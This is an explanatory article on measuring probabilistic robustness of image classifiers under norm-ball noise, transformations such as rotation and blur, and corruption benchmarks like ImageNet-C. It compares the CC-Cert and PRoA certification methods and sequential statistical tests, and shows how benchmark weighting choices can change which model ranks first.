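# Probabilistic robustness over natural transformations and generative-model neighborhoods

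## What is a perturbation neighborhood, and why look beyond the norm ball?

Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a classifier still gives the right answer after a random change to its input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A network can be very accurate on clean pictures and still change its label when someone alters a picture slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to see. An adversarial example is an altered picture that the network labels incorrectly.

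A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which gives 3,072 numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The simplest way to define a small change is to choose a distance between these lists and a radius, and allow every image within that radius of the original. This set of images is called a norm ball. The L-infinity norm measures the distance between two images as the largest change to any single number, while the L2 norm uses straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, about 0.031, which lets every color value change by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale.

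The set of altered versions that an evaluation considers is the perturbation neighborhood, and the norm ball is much the most common one. Write h for the classifier, x for the image and y for its true label. The classifier has worst-case robustness at x if h(x') = y for every x' in the neighborhood (papers usually say "adversarial robustness"). A single bad x' is enough to fail, which is a sensible standard when an attacker is out looking for it. Probabilistic robustness replaces "every" with a probability:

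PR(x) = P( h(x') = y ), with x' drawn at random from a distribution around x.

The measure goes back to *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). In it, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues estimated the probability that a network violates a required property when its inputs are drawn from a distribution they called an "input model". Because that probability can be tiny, they adapted multi-level splitting, a sampling method for rare events. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, used the name "probabilistic robustness" and gave the usual argument for it, that real inputs come from distributions no adversary controls and that practical networks are unlikely to meet a worst-case standard. Their probability is taken over all the inputs a network receives, whereas PR(x) is taken over the neighborhood of a single input x.

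### The right answer, or the first answer?

Papers differ on what the classifier's answer on a perturbed image has to match. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the true label, as in the formula above. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a guide to the field, uses the classifier's own answer on the unaltered image, so the condition becomes h(x') = h(x). The second version needs no labels, but it gives a perfect score on any image for which the classifier always gives the same wrong answer. A classifier with 80% clean accuracy whose answers never change under perturbation has an average score of 80% under the first version and 100% under the second.

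One way around this is to leave out the images that the classifier gets wrong to begin with, because the two conventions coincide on the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models. They also report that the code behind an earlier training method seemed to count initially misclassified images in its robustness score, and they corrected for this in their own runs. With those images left out, the score has to be reported alongside clean accuracy, since a poor classifier can be very steady on the few images it gets right.

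The obvious way to summarize PR(x) over a test set is to average it. PRBench also reports the share of images whose PR(x) reaches a threshold such as 95%. If half the images score 100% and half score 90%, the average is 95% but only half reach 95%, whereas all of them would if every image scored 95%.

### A set, and a distribution over it

Worst-case robustness depends only on which altered images are in the neighborhood, while probabilistic robustness also depends on how often each one occurs. Wang and colleagues use one symbol for the allowed set and another for the perturbation distribution, which must put all its probability inside that set.

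PR depends on how likely each perturbation in the neighborhood is, as well as on which perturbations the neighborhood contains. Suppose a classifier recognizes a truck at any tilt up to 20 degrees either way and fails beyond that, and the neighborhood is every tilt up to 30 degrees. The classifier is not worst-case robust over this neighborhood. Its PR is two thirds if all angles are equally likely, and about 96% if the angles follow a bell curve centered at zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, cut off at 30.

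A probabilistic robustness score therefore means little unless its distribution is stated. The distribution can also depend on the image. For example, Wang and colleagues note that camera noise grows in dark regions and that motion blur depends on how fast the object moves. They call the uniform and Gaussian distributions in the literature "merely illustrative" and expect the assessor to supply and justify a distribution that suits the application, which they consider often infeasible. Zhao wants the distribution to reflect the system's operational profile, an estimate of how often each condition occurs in actual use. These positions are compatible, but together they present some difficulty, because the definition depends most on the distribution, which evaluators are unlikely to have.

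### One form for all the alternatives

Nothing in the formula for PR(x) requires a norm ball. The alternatives all fit one pattern,

x' = T(x, z), with z drawn from a distribution,

where T is a procedure that makes an altered image and z holds whatever varies from one draw to the next. The score is then the probability that h(T(x, z)) = y.

| Neighborhood | What z is | What T does |
|---|---|---|
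| Norm ball | one small number for every color value | adds z to the image |
| Parameterized transformation | a few numbers, such as a rotation angle | rotates, shifts or blurs the image by that amount |
| Corruption family | a corruption type and a severity | applies, say, fog at the third of five levels |
| Latent neighborhood | a latent code close to the code of x | runs a generative model on z to produce an image |

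A generative model is a network that produces new examples resembling its training data, and a latent code z is the vector it starts from. In that last row, x affects only where the evaluator looks for z.

Norm-ball noise is therefore the special case T(x, z) = x + z. It differs from the other transformations in the number of independent components in z, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with one for a rotation. In every row, the basic estimate comes from drawing many values of z, applying T, and counting how often the classifier is right.

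The alternatives to a norm ball also require label preservation, meaning that the altered image must still belong to its original class. This is usually assumed inside a small norm ball. But a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and a classifier that labels it "9" is correct. The choice of T and the range of z must exclude such cases, or the score will count correct answers as failures.

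### What random noise does in 3,072 dimensions

Why not stay with the norm ball and sample it thoroughly? The trouble is geometric, and the arithmetic is short.

Uniform noise from the L-infinity ball of radius ε = 8/255 shifts each of the 3,072 color values independently by an amount between −ε and ε. Each shift has variance ε²/3, so its standard deviation is about 0.018. The perturbation's squared L2 length averages 3,072 × ε²/3, so its L2 length is about 1.0.

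A direction fixed in advance is a particular pattern of changes across the image, written as a vector u of length 1. The component of the noise along u is the sum of the products uᵢzᵢ. Its variance is ε²/3 times the sum of the uᵢ², and that sum is 1, so its typical size is again 0.018, whatever the pattern. The noise has a length of 1.0, but it is spread so evenly over 3,072 directions that hardly any of it lies along a given one.

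An attacker limited to the same ball, by contrast, can shift every color value by the full ε in the direction that agrees with u. If u weights all the values equally, this moves the image ε√3072, or about 1.74, along u, which is 96 times the typical random component. The chance that random noise moves the image even a tenth of that far is below one in a million, by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sums of independent terms). A classifier whose answer flips only once the image has moved by 0.5 along u would therefore fail the worst-case test but pass on practically every random draw.

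Real networks show something similar. In PRBench, a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image network) with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 keeps the right answer on 97.6% of uniform draws at radius 8/255. Its accuracy is 0.0% under a 20-step gradient attack, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error. At this radius, the probabilistic score barely differs across the ten training methods compared, ranging from 97.6% to 99.7%, while accuracy under the attack ranges from 0% to 54%.

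The one-direction picture is a simplification. A network can be sensitive in many directions at once, and even random noise this small can then cause failures. With ordinary training on CINIC-10, a larger dataset that mixes CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet photographs, the same architecture keeps the right answer on only 66.8% of draws at the same radius.

Random noise essentially never produces a coordinated change. Brightening the whole image, for example, is one fixed direction in the sense above, with every value increasing together. The noise typically has a component of 0.018 along that direction, which changes brightness by about a twelfth of one step on the 0–255 scale. An evaluator would therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of brightness changes by drawing a million random samples from the ball, even though a passing cloud changes brightness a lot.

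A rotated image is even further from the original. A turn of 5 degrees, which a person would hardly notice, moves a point 12 pixels from the center by about one pixel. If a sharp edge between a dark area at 0.2 and a light one at 0.8 runs through that point, the color values there can change by 0.6, roughly nineteen times what the ball allows. One such change is enough to put the rotated image outside the ball.

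Enlarging the ball until it includes the rotated image does not help. Every color value lies between 0 and 1, so every image is within 0.5 of plain mid-gray. L-infinity balls of radius 0.5 around an image of a cat and an image of a truck therefore both contain the same gray image, and no classifier can label it correctly for both. Sampling randomly from the larger ball does not help either. The rotated versions of an image form a one-dimensional curve in a 3,072-dimensional space, and uniform draws look like heavy static and practically never land near that curve, so an evaluator has to sample rotations directly to learn how a classifier handles them.

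### What current evaluations sample

Most papers that evaluate probabilistic robustness sample perturbations from a norm ball. Zhao tabulates fifteen papers on evaluating probabilistic robustness and related measures, starting in 2019. Twelve use norm-bounded noise, two use semantic transformations such as rotation and translation, and one changes characters in the text prompt of an image generator. Zhao's own definition of probabilistic robustness also specifies a norm ball. The table leaves out corruption benchmarks, which average accuracy over synthetic degradations and seldom use the term "probabilistic robustness", so it understates how much testing uses natural-looking changes.

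PRBench still samples in norm balls. It uses uniform noise by default, with Gaussian and Laplace noise as variants, and all three stay within the chosen radius. For each test image, it draws 100 points at each of four radii, from 8/255 to 0.12 (larger for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits). A hundred draws give only a coarse estimate, since a classifier that fails on 3% of perturbations will classify all 100 correctly about one time in twenty.

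The benchmark's best-known suggestion, offered as a deliberately bold hypothesis, is that there may be limited practical need for training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness. It is based on the finding that adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case examples from the norm ball, also raises probabilistic robustness. At radius 0.12, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 keeps the right answer on 94.9% of uniform draws, against 47.1% for the ordinary one. The evidence for norm-ball noise is strong, but training and testing both used pixel-wise norm balls, so the result gives no particular reason to expect the same benefit for a tilted camera or a foggy lens.

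Newer work on training also relies on pixel distance. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and train networks to raise it. Their perturbation distribution is a Gaussian centered on the original image. It has no hard edge, so the neighborhood is not strictly a ball, but the probability of an altered image still depends only on its L2 distance from the original.

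*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) defines probabilistic robustness inside a norm ball, as is usual, but measures it under six corruptions: defocus, motion blur, staining, saturation, pixelation and brightness changes. The tests use PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images in nine classes. ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 90.7%, and its probabilistic robustness is 77.0% under saturation changes, 66.0% under defocus and 40.2% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 does better under defocus, at 72.3%, but about the same under motion blur, at 40.7%.

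These numbers are much more informative for a pathology lab than a score for pixel noise. They fit the form T(x, z), with z as the severity of the blur or stain, but not the paper's own definition, because a visibly blurred slide will generally lie well outside any small norm ball. The paper also gives no distribution over severities. A score of 40.2% for motion blur could come from mild blur that causes errors more than half the time, or from a mixture of mild blur that rarely causes errors and severe blur that nearly always does. A lab whose microscope shakes slightly would want to know the error rate for mild blur alone.

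## How is robustness measured over transformations such as rotation and blur?

When only one or two parameters vary, a few hundred random draws give a rough estimate of PR(x), subject to sampling error. An engineer who has to vouch for the system will want a firmer claim, such as that the classifier fails on fewer than 5% of angles for this image, made using a procedure that is wrong at most once in 10,000 times. The 5% is the tolerance, and the 0.0001 is the error chance, written δ. Certifying an image means making such a claim about it.

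Zhao's survey covers two estimators of robustness to semantic changes such as rotation and blur, and both can certify images. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) estimates a failure probability from how much the classifier's output changes. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) counts failures and keeps sampling until the count is enough to decide whether to certify the image. Both methods need the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights, so they work on networks of any size.

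### The half-gap lemma

An image classifier usually outputs a probability for every class and labels the image with the most probable one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two highest probabilities on the unaltered image, and let g be half the gap between them, (p₁ − p₂)/2. Let M be the largest change that a transformation causes in any class's probability. Both methods rely on the lemma that the label stays the same if M is less than g.

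The top class starts at p₁ and loses less than g, so it ends above p₁ − g, which is the midpoint between p₁ and p₂. Every other class starts at p₂ or lower and gains less than g, so it ends below p₂ + g, which is the same midpoint, and therefore below the top class.

The label can stay the same even when M is not below g. Suppose a ten-class network gives "truck" a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, so that g is 0.425. After a rotation, it gives "truck" 0.46 and each of the other nine classes 0.06. The label is still "truck" by a wide margin, but M is 0.44, which is above g. The probability that M stays below g is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the label stays the same, and this bound can be loose.

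The bound also applies to stability, not correctness, so an image can pass if the network gives it the same wrong label under every transformation. Pautov and colleagues therefore count an image in their certified accuracy only if the network also labels the original correctly.

### CC-Cert: a bound from the size of the changes

CC-Cert puts an upper limit on the probability that M reaches g. It starts from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity reaches a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Applying this to e^(tM) instead of M gives the Chernoff–Cramér bound, which holds for every positive t:

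P( M ≥ g ) ≤ E[ e^(tM) ] / e^(tg).

The exponential makes the bound very small when the changes stay well below g. For example, if M never exceeds 0.1 and g is 0.25, then t = 100 gives a bound of about 3 in 10 million, and a larger t gives a smaller bound.

The mean of e^(tM) is unknown, so CC-Cert estimates it from samples. It draws 200 random transformations, averages e^(tM) over them for each of 500 values of t, and keeps the lowest of the resulting bounds. It repeats this 30 times, takes the highest of the 30 results, and divides by 0.9. If a batch misses the larger changes, its average and bound will be too low, and taking the highest of 30 results makes such an underestimate less likely.

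How much less likely depends on the coefficient of variation of e^(tM), its standard deviation divided by its mean. Call it C. Pautov and colleagues prove that the final figure falls below the true Chernoff–Cramér bound with probability less than

( 1 / (1 + 200 × 0.1² / C²) )³⁰.

This is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ when C is 1, which is negligible, but 0.55 when C is 10, which makes the guarantee useless. The theorem assumes that C is about 1 and that e^(tM) has positive skew, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. The proof uses only the first assumption. It also treats t as fixed, whereas the algorithm picks whichever t gives the lowest bound in each batch, and this selection favors underestimates.

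CC-Cert can greatly underestimate the probability of rare failures. Suppose that nearly every rotation changes the probabilities by 0.01, but a narrow band containing one in 10,000 angles flips the label. There is a 55% chance that all 6,000 draws miss the band. If they do, every observed change is tiny, and CC-Cert gives a failure probability far below 10⁻¹⁰, although the true one is 10⁻⁴. The theorem does not cover this case, because C is close to 100 for large t. But the evaluator cannot tell this from the sample, since a sample that misses the band also gives a low estimate of C.

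Without such an assumption, establishing a small failure probability takes many runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on ordinary software, gives the standard formula. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is about ln(1/δ)/n at confidence 1 − δ, or 3/n at 95% confidence. A limit of 10⁻¹⁰ would take 30 billion runs, whereas CC-Cert reports results at that tolerance from 6,000. Pautov and colleagues present this reduction as an advantage over an exact binomial interval, which uses only the number of label flips, while CC-Cert uses the size of every change. The advantage holds as long as the tail of M behaves as assumed.

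One result for CC-Cert suggests that its bound on failure probability does not always hold. The paper compares certified accuracy with grid accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly at every setting on a grid with 20 values for each transformation. For scaling combined with brightness changes on CIFAR-10, CC-Cert certifies that 10.4% of 500 images have a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰, but grid accuracy is 10.2%. If both figures cover the same images and settings, the network mislabels at least one certified image at some setting on the grid. A network that errs at one brightness normally errs at neighboring ones too, so that image's failure probability is unlikely to be below 10⁻¹⁰.

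CC-Cert is conservative in most of the other tests. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model has a grid accuracy of 73.4%, and CC-Cert certifies 71.0% of images at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 64.6% at 10⁻¹⁰. For contrast changes of up to 40%, grid accuracy is 91.6%, but CC-Cert certifies only 69.6% of images at 10⁻⁴. Lower contrast can shift the class probabilities considerably without changing the top class, so the half-gap condition may explain much of that difference.

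Combining transformations can reduce accuracy far more than applying either alone. The same model has a grid accuracy of 58.4% for brightness changes of up to 40%, but 0.0% when contrast varies too. Part of this drop may be due to how the neighborhood is defined. If contrast drops to 60% and brightness then drops by 0.4, every color value below two thirds becomes black, and it is doubtful that a human would still give the picture its original label.

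### PRoA: sampling until the answer is clear

PRoA simplifies the statistics by recording only whether M stayed below g on each draw. After each batch of draws, it computes the share s that met this condition and a margin of error ε. With a tolerance of 5%, it certifies the image once s − ε is at least 95%, rejects it once s + ε is below 95%, and otherwise draws another batch, up to a set limit.

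The margin after n draws is

ε(n) = √( [ 0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8 ] / n ).

This is an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality, due to Shengjia Zhao and colleagues (2016). *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) had already used it with the same constants. The ordinary inequality requires the number of draws to be fixed in advance, while the adaptive version lets the evaluator stop at any time, even based on the results so far.

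PRoA could do without the half-gap lemma. CC-Cert has to measure how far the probabilities moved because its bound uses the size of M, but PRoA reduces each draw to a yes or a no. It could instead record whether the network's label for the transformed image is correct. This would take no extra runs of the network, which has already produced the label, and would never count a correct answer as a failure.

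### What 3,830 samples buy

If an image never fails, PRoA takes about 3,830 draws to certify, with δ = 0.0001, that its failure probability is below 5%. Since s is 100%, the margin has to shrink to 0.05, which the formula gives at that number of draws.

An exact binomial test needs 180 samples. If the failure probability were 5% or more, the chance of n successes in a row would be at most 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 0.0001 at n = 180.

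That is a factor of 21, and most of it comes from the Hoeffding inequality rather than adaptive stopping. With the number of draws fixed in advance, the ordinary Hoeffding inequality would need 1,981 draws. Its margin is wide enough for the worst case, in which outcomes split evenly between success and failure, even though a share close to 100% varies much less. Adaptive stopping then roughly doubles the number of draws.

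The 180-draw test is weak because it allows no failures. An image with a true failure probability of 1% is well inside the tolerance, but it passes this test only 16% of the time. A test with 500 draws can allow eight failures and would certify the same image about 93% of the time. The evaluator has to choose between these tests before seeing any results, and the right choice depends on the unknown failure probability.

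After a disappointing result, the evaluator cannot validly draw more samples and test again. Each test is another chance to certify a bad image by luck, and the first test has already used the entire allowed error probability of 0.0001. With the adaptive bound, the evaluator can check the results after every batch and keep sampling for as long as necessary.

PRoA also needs far fewer draws to reject an image on which the model often fails than to certify a robust one. At the same δ, it can reject an image after about 45 draws if the model fails on half of them. Zhang and colleagues report sample counts for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Certifying an image at that level takes at least 6,900 draws, but a ResNet-50 averages only 2,420 per image under blur, because it fails often on most blurred images and PRoA rejects them quickly. Under rotation,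 where PRoA certifies 54% of images, the average is 5,820.

PRoA needs the most samples for images whose failure rate is close to the tolerance. With δ = 0.0001, it needs about 10,700 samples to certify an image that fails on 2% of draws. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues stopped at 10,000 samples, which left 14 of 500 images undecided.

### Cheaper tests with the same freedom to stop

There has been little new work on estimators designed for transformations since 2022, and CC-Cert is still used. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) uses it to certify compressed networks. Statistical methods have improved, however, and PRoA could adopt a better test for counts without any other change, because it only counts successes.

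The most useful candidate is a test from *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024). Randomized smoothing, which labels an image by a vote over noisy copies, is a different task, but it also requires deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold. The test is based on an imaginary betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether each draw will be a success, at odds that are fair if the success probability is exactly 95%. If it is, the chance of ever reaching $10,000 is at most one in 10,000. An evaluator can therefore check the gambler's wealth after every draw and rule out 95% as soon as it reaches $10,000.

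The gambler splits each stake according to the success rate so far, adjusted slightly so that an early surprise cannot wipe out the whole sum. If every draw succeeds, the wealth passes $10,000 at draw 245. The exact test, which does not permit early looks, needs 180 draws, and PRoA, which does, needs 3,830. For the image that fails on 2% of draws, the betting test needs roughly 1,100 samples instead of 10,700. In Voráček's own experiments on CIFAR-10, the betting test took an average of 531 samples to decide whether an image was robust at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier method that tests in stages.

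| Test, for a failure probability below 5% at δ = 0.0001 | Draws needed without a failure | Valid at any stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 180 | no |
| Betting | 245 | yes |
| Hoeffding | 1,981 | no |
| Adaptive Hoeffding (PRoA) | about 3,830 | yes |

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, argue for the exact binomial test and criticize PRoA for using the approximate Agresti-Coull interval, but Zhang and colleagues use that interval only as a baseline for comparison. Mu and Lim also misinterpret their own example, in which two failures in 30 draws give the approximate interval a lower limit of 1.5%. This is evidence that the failure probability is above 1%, but they read it as evidence that it is below. Their preference for an exact test is still sound. They say that their method extends to transformations, though they test it only on L-infinity balls.

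Proving robustness for some of the inputs also reduces the number of samples needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates the savings for software. If a proof covers 99.9% of the inputs, by probability, the evaluator can sample only from the rest, which reduces the number of runs from three billion to three million. Rotation has a single parameter, so splitting its range in this way looks feasible wherever a formal verifier can handle some of the angles.

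### Random, grid and certified accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The standard model had ordinary training, and the adversarial model was trained on worst-case examples from an L2 ball. They reported three scores for each transformation. Random accuracy is the share of right answers on randomly transformed images. Grid accuracy has the same meaning as in CC-Cert. Certified accuracy is the share of images that PRoA certifies, here with a tolerance of 5% and δ = 0.0001.

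| Transformation | Standard: random | Standard: grid | Standard: certified | Adversarial: random | Adversarial: grid | Adversarial: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, up to 35° | 76.8% | 26.9% | 32.0% | 74.5% | 16.5% | 15.4% |
| Translation, up to 30% | 89.6% | 62.8% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 56.5% | 61.7% |
| Scaling, 70–130% | 86.9% | 45.4% | 67.1% | 74.4% | 34.4% | 35.9% |
| Hue | 89.9% | 76.9% | 79.6% | 55.1% | 57.6% | 55.7% |
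| Saturation | 93.9% | 92.3% | 96.4% | 76.4% | 74.5% | 80.3% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 30% | 92.7% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 73.9% | 31.5% | 35.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 18.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 42.9% | 3.7% | 18.8% |

The standard model's rotation scores are so far apart because they combine angles in different ways. A classifier that gets every image right on 90% of angles and wrong on the other 10% would have a random accuracy of 90%, but a grid accuracy and certified accuracy of zero. The standard model is a milder case. If it almost never misclassifies the 32.0% of images with a certificate, it must get the rest right on about two thirds of angles for the average to reach 76.8%. It misclassifies most images at some angles in the 70-degree range.

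Certified accuracy can exceed grid accuracy because certification tolerates some failures. An image that fails at a single grid angle doesn't count towards grid accuracy, but it can still be certified if failures make up less than 5% of the range. Grid accuracy also depends on the grid's spacing, since adding settings can lower it but never raise it.

A reader also cannot recover the average accuracy from the certified share. Mu and Lim derive limits on one given the other. Leaving aside their correction for testing errors, if 32% of images fail on fewer than 5% of angles, average accuracy could be as low as 30%, with the other images always misclassified, or as high as 97%, with each of the others failing on just over 5% of angles. Evaluators should report random accuracy if they care about the long-run error rate, and the certified share if they want to know how many images the network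 handles reliably.

Robustness to norm-ball attacks does not carry over reliably to these transformations, which matters for PRBench's suggestion that adversarial training may make special training for probabilistic robustness largely unnecessary. Under blur, adversarial training raises certified accuracy from 3.4% to 18.8% and more than doubles random accuracy, probably because adversarially trained networks rely less on the fine detail that blur removes. For the other six transformations, the adversarial model has lower certified accuracy than the standard one. Certified accuracy falls from 32.0% to 15.4% under rotation, although random accuracy hardly changes, and from 84.1% to 35.7% under brightness and contrast changes. A third network, trained against a perceptual attack that limits visible difference instead of pixel distance, has a certified accuracy of 12.9% under both rotation and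 blur.

*CC-Cert* offers a more direct remedy, training on the transformation itself. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 50 degrees, this raises the certified share from 16.4% to 97.6% at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. But for shifts of up to 20% on CIFAR-10, it lowers the certified share from 35.2% to 25.6%.

Part of the difference between the standard and adversarial models may come from the half-gap condition. For the standard model, certified accuracy is above grid accuracy in every row, as expected given the tolerance. For the adversarial model, it is below grid accuracy under rotation and hue. Adversarially trained networks tend to give less confident probabilities, which makes g smaller and the condition harder to meet, even when the label never changes. Grid accuracy depends only on labels, and the standard model also scores higher on it for those six transformations, so the ranking is probably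 real.

Two of the adversarial model's results are hard to explain. Under hue changes, its grid accuracy is higher than its random accuracy, although being right at every setting should be harder than being right at a random one. Under saturation changes, 80.3% of images are certified, but random accuracy is only 76.4%. If the network labeled every certified image correctly at least 95% of the time, those images would contribute at least 76.3 points of that accuracy, so the network would have to be wrong almost every time on the remaining fifth. The certified images may include some that the network labels consistently but wrongly. The published pseudocode for PRoA records whether the original label is correct but does not use this when deciding whether to certify an image.

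The blur parameter is the squared radius, which goes up to 9, so the radius can reach 3 pixels on an image only 32 pixels wide. People might also struggle to recognize many of these blurred images. If the draws are uniform in the squared radius, as the stated range suggests, more than half have a radius above 2 pixels. Drawing uniformly on a different scale would change the score.

### Reading the ImageNet results

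Zhang and colleagues compared four pretrained networks on 500 ImageNet images and found that the ranking depended on the transformation. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a vision transformer had the lowest share of certified images under rotation (41%) but the highest under blur (30%). It also had the highest clean accuracy, 85.2%.

With δ = 0.0001, the ResNet-50 has a certified accuracy of 57.8% under rotation. By the paper's definition, this means that 57.8% of images have a less than 5% chance of producing an adversarial example. PRoA either rejected the other 42.2% or could not decide. In the paper's discussion, this is reversed, and the 57.8% are described as having a chance of more than 5%.

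The 99.99% confidence reported with the 57.8% figure applies to each image's certificate, not to the figure as an estimate for all of ImageNet. For a random sample of 500 images, the sampling error is about ±4 percentage points at 95% confidence, however small δ is. On CIFAR-10, tightening δ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³⁰ lowers the standard model's certified accuracy under rotation from 32.0% to 30.3%, which is a smaller change than the sampling error of about 3 points for 1,000 test images.

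## What does a score on a family of image corruptions measure?

A corruption test applies a fixed list of corruptions, whereas a rotation test samples from a range of angles. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) compiled the standard list in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It has 15 types of corruption, each at five severities. They applied all 75 combinations to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and named the resulting 3.75 million images ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

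| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most corruption types imitate a particular fault. Shot noise occurs because light arrives as discrete photons, impulse noise resembles the stray pixels that bit errors cause, and zoom blur appears when a camera moves quickly towards an object. The elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image.

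In T(x, z), z is one of 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. Some corruptions also have a random element, such as the shape of a fog cloud, but the published files contain only one draw per image and severity. PR(x) is the share of the 75 versions of x that the classifier labels correctly. The average of PR(x) over all images is the classifier's average accuracy on ImageNet-C. Average accuracy is therefore a probabilistic robustness score under a perturbation distribution that gives each combination a probability of 1/75.

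Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions, weighted by their approximate real-world frequency. Their benchmark weights corruptions equally, without counting how often each occurs in real photographs, so it treats thick frost on the lens and slightly brighter daylight as equally common.

### Mean corruption error

The benchmark's official score is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and it is not a probability. For a corruption type c, let E(c, s) be the classifier's error rate at severity s, and let A(c, s) be the error rate of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The corruption error for that type is

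CE(c) = [ E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5) ] / [ A(c, 1) + … + A(c, 5) ],

and mCE is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise.

A network that does worse than AlexNet can score above 100. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has an mCE of 104.4. The mCE is easy to misread as an error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, but its average error rate is about 61%, which comes from multiplying each of its corruption errors by AlexNet's error rate for that corruption type and averaging the results.

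Dividing by AlexNet's error also changes the weight of each corruption. One extra percentage point of error on brightness raises mCE 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer errors on brightness. Up to a constant factor, mCE is the error rate under a distribution in which brightness has a probability of 9.1% and impulse noise 5.6%, instead of 6.7% each. These weights depend on how well a 2012 network handled each corruption, which has no obvious connection to how often either one occurs in camera images.

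Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. Its error rises by about 37 points under corruption, from 23.9% to 61%, while AlexNet's rises by about 35, from 43.5% to 79%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images.

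An mCE also depends on the reference network. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) computes mCE for models that answer questions about pictures, using 49 corruption types and the weakest model on each test as the reference. Qwen3-VL-30B's mCE of 62.9 on one of these tests is therefore not comparable with ResNet-50's 76.7.

### How the weights can decide the winner

Here is an invented example with two classifiers whose accuracy differs only on noise and blur.

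| | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Average over ImageNet-C's 15 types | Half blur, half weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 66.7% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 66.0% | 70% |

Model A scores higher than model B on the benchmark, which has three types of noise and four types of each of the other kinds of corruption. If the deployed camera's images are affected only by blur and bad weather, in equal parts, model B scores ten points higher.

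Model A leads by 30 points on noise and trails by 20 on blur, so it scores higher overall whenever noise has more than two thirds of the weight of blur. In ImageNet-C, noise has three quarters of the weight of blur. If the benchmark had included a fifth type of blur, on which each model had the same accuracy as on the other four, model B would have led by 66.3% to 65.6%.

In real results too, the choice of corruption types can determine which method ranks first. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares methods for adjusting CLIP, a model that labels an image by matching it to text descriptions, while it is in use. The paper's own method, PTA, averages 26.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and an earlier one, TDA, averages 25.8%. But TDA is ahead on the weather types, by 40.8% to 39.9%, and on the digital types. Without the three noise types, TDA would lead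 overall by 29.5% to 29.4%. Both overall differences are so small that the methods are practically tied.

Researchers also disagree about which severities and types to include. *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) reports results only at severity 5, which it describes as standard in work on test-time adaptation. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. The label is then no longer preserved, so a wrong answer at that severity may be weak evidence about the classifier. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) averages over 95 corruptions because it includes four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning models. All three papers report accuracy on ImageNet-C, but under different perturbation distributions.

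### Spacing severity by what people can see

The five severities are five settings of a program, and the same setting can affect different images differently. The same increase in brightness may make the object clearer in a dark photograph but wash it out in a pale one. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures severity on the image itself, using visual information fidelity, a standard estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives. Its scale runs from 0 for an untouched image to 1 for one with no information left.

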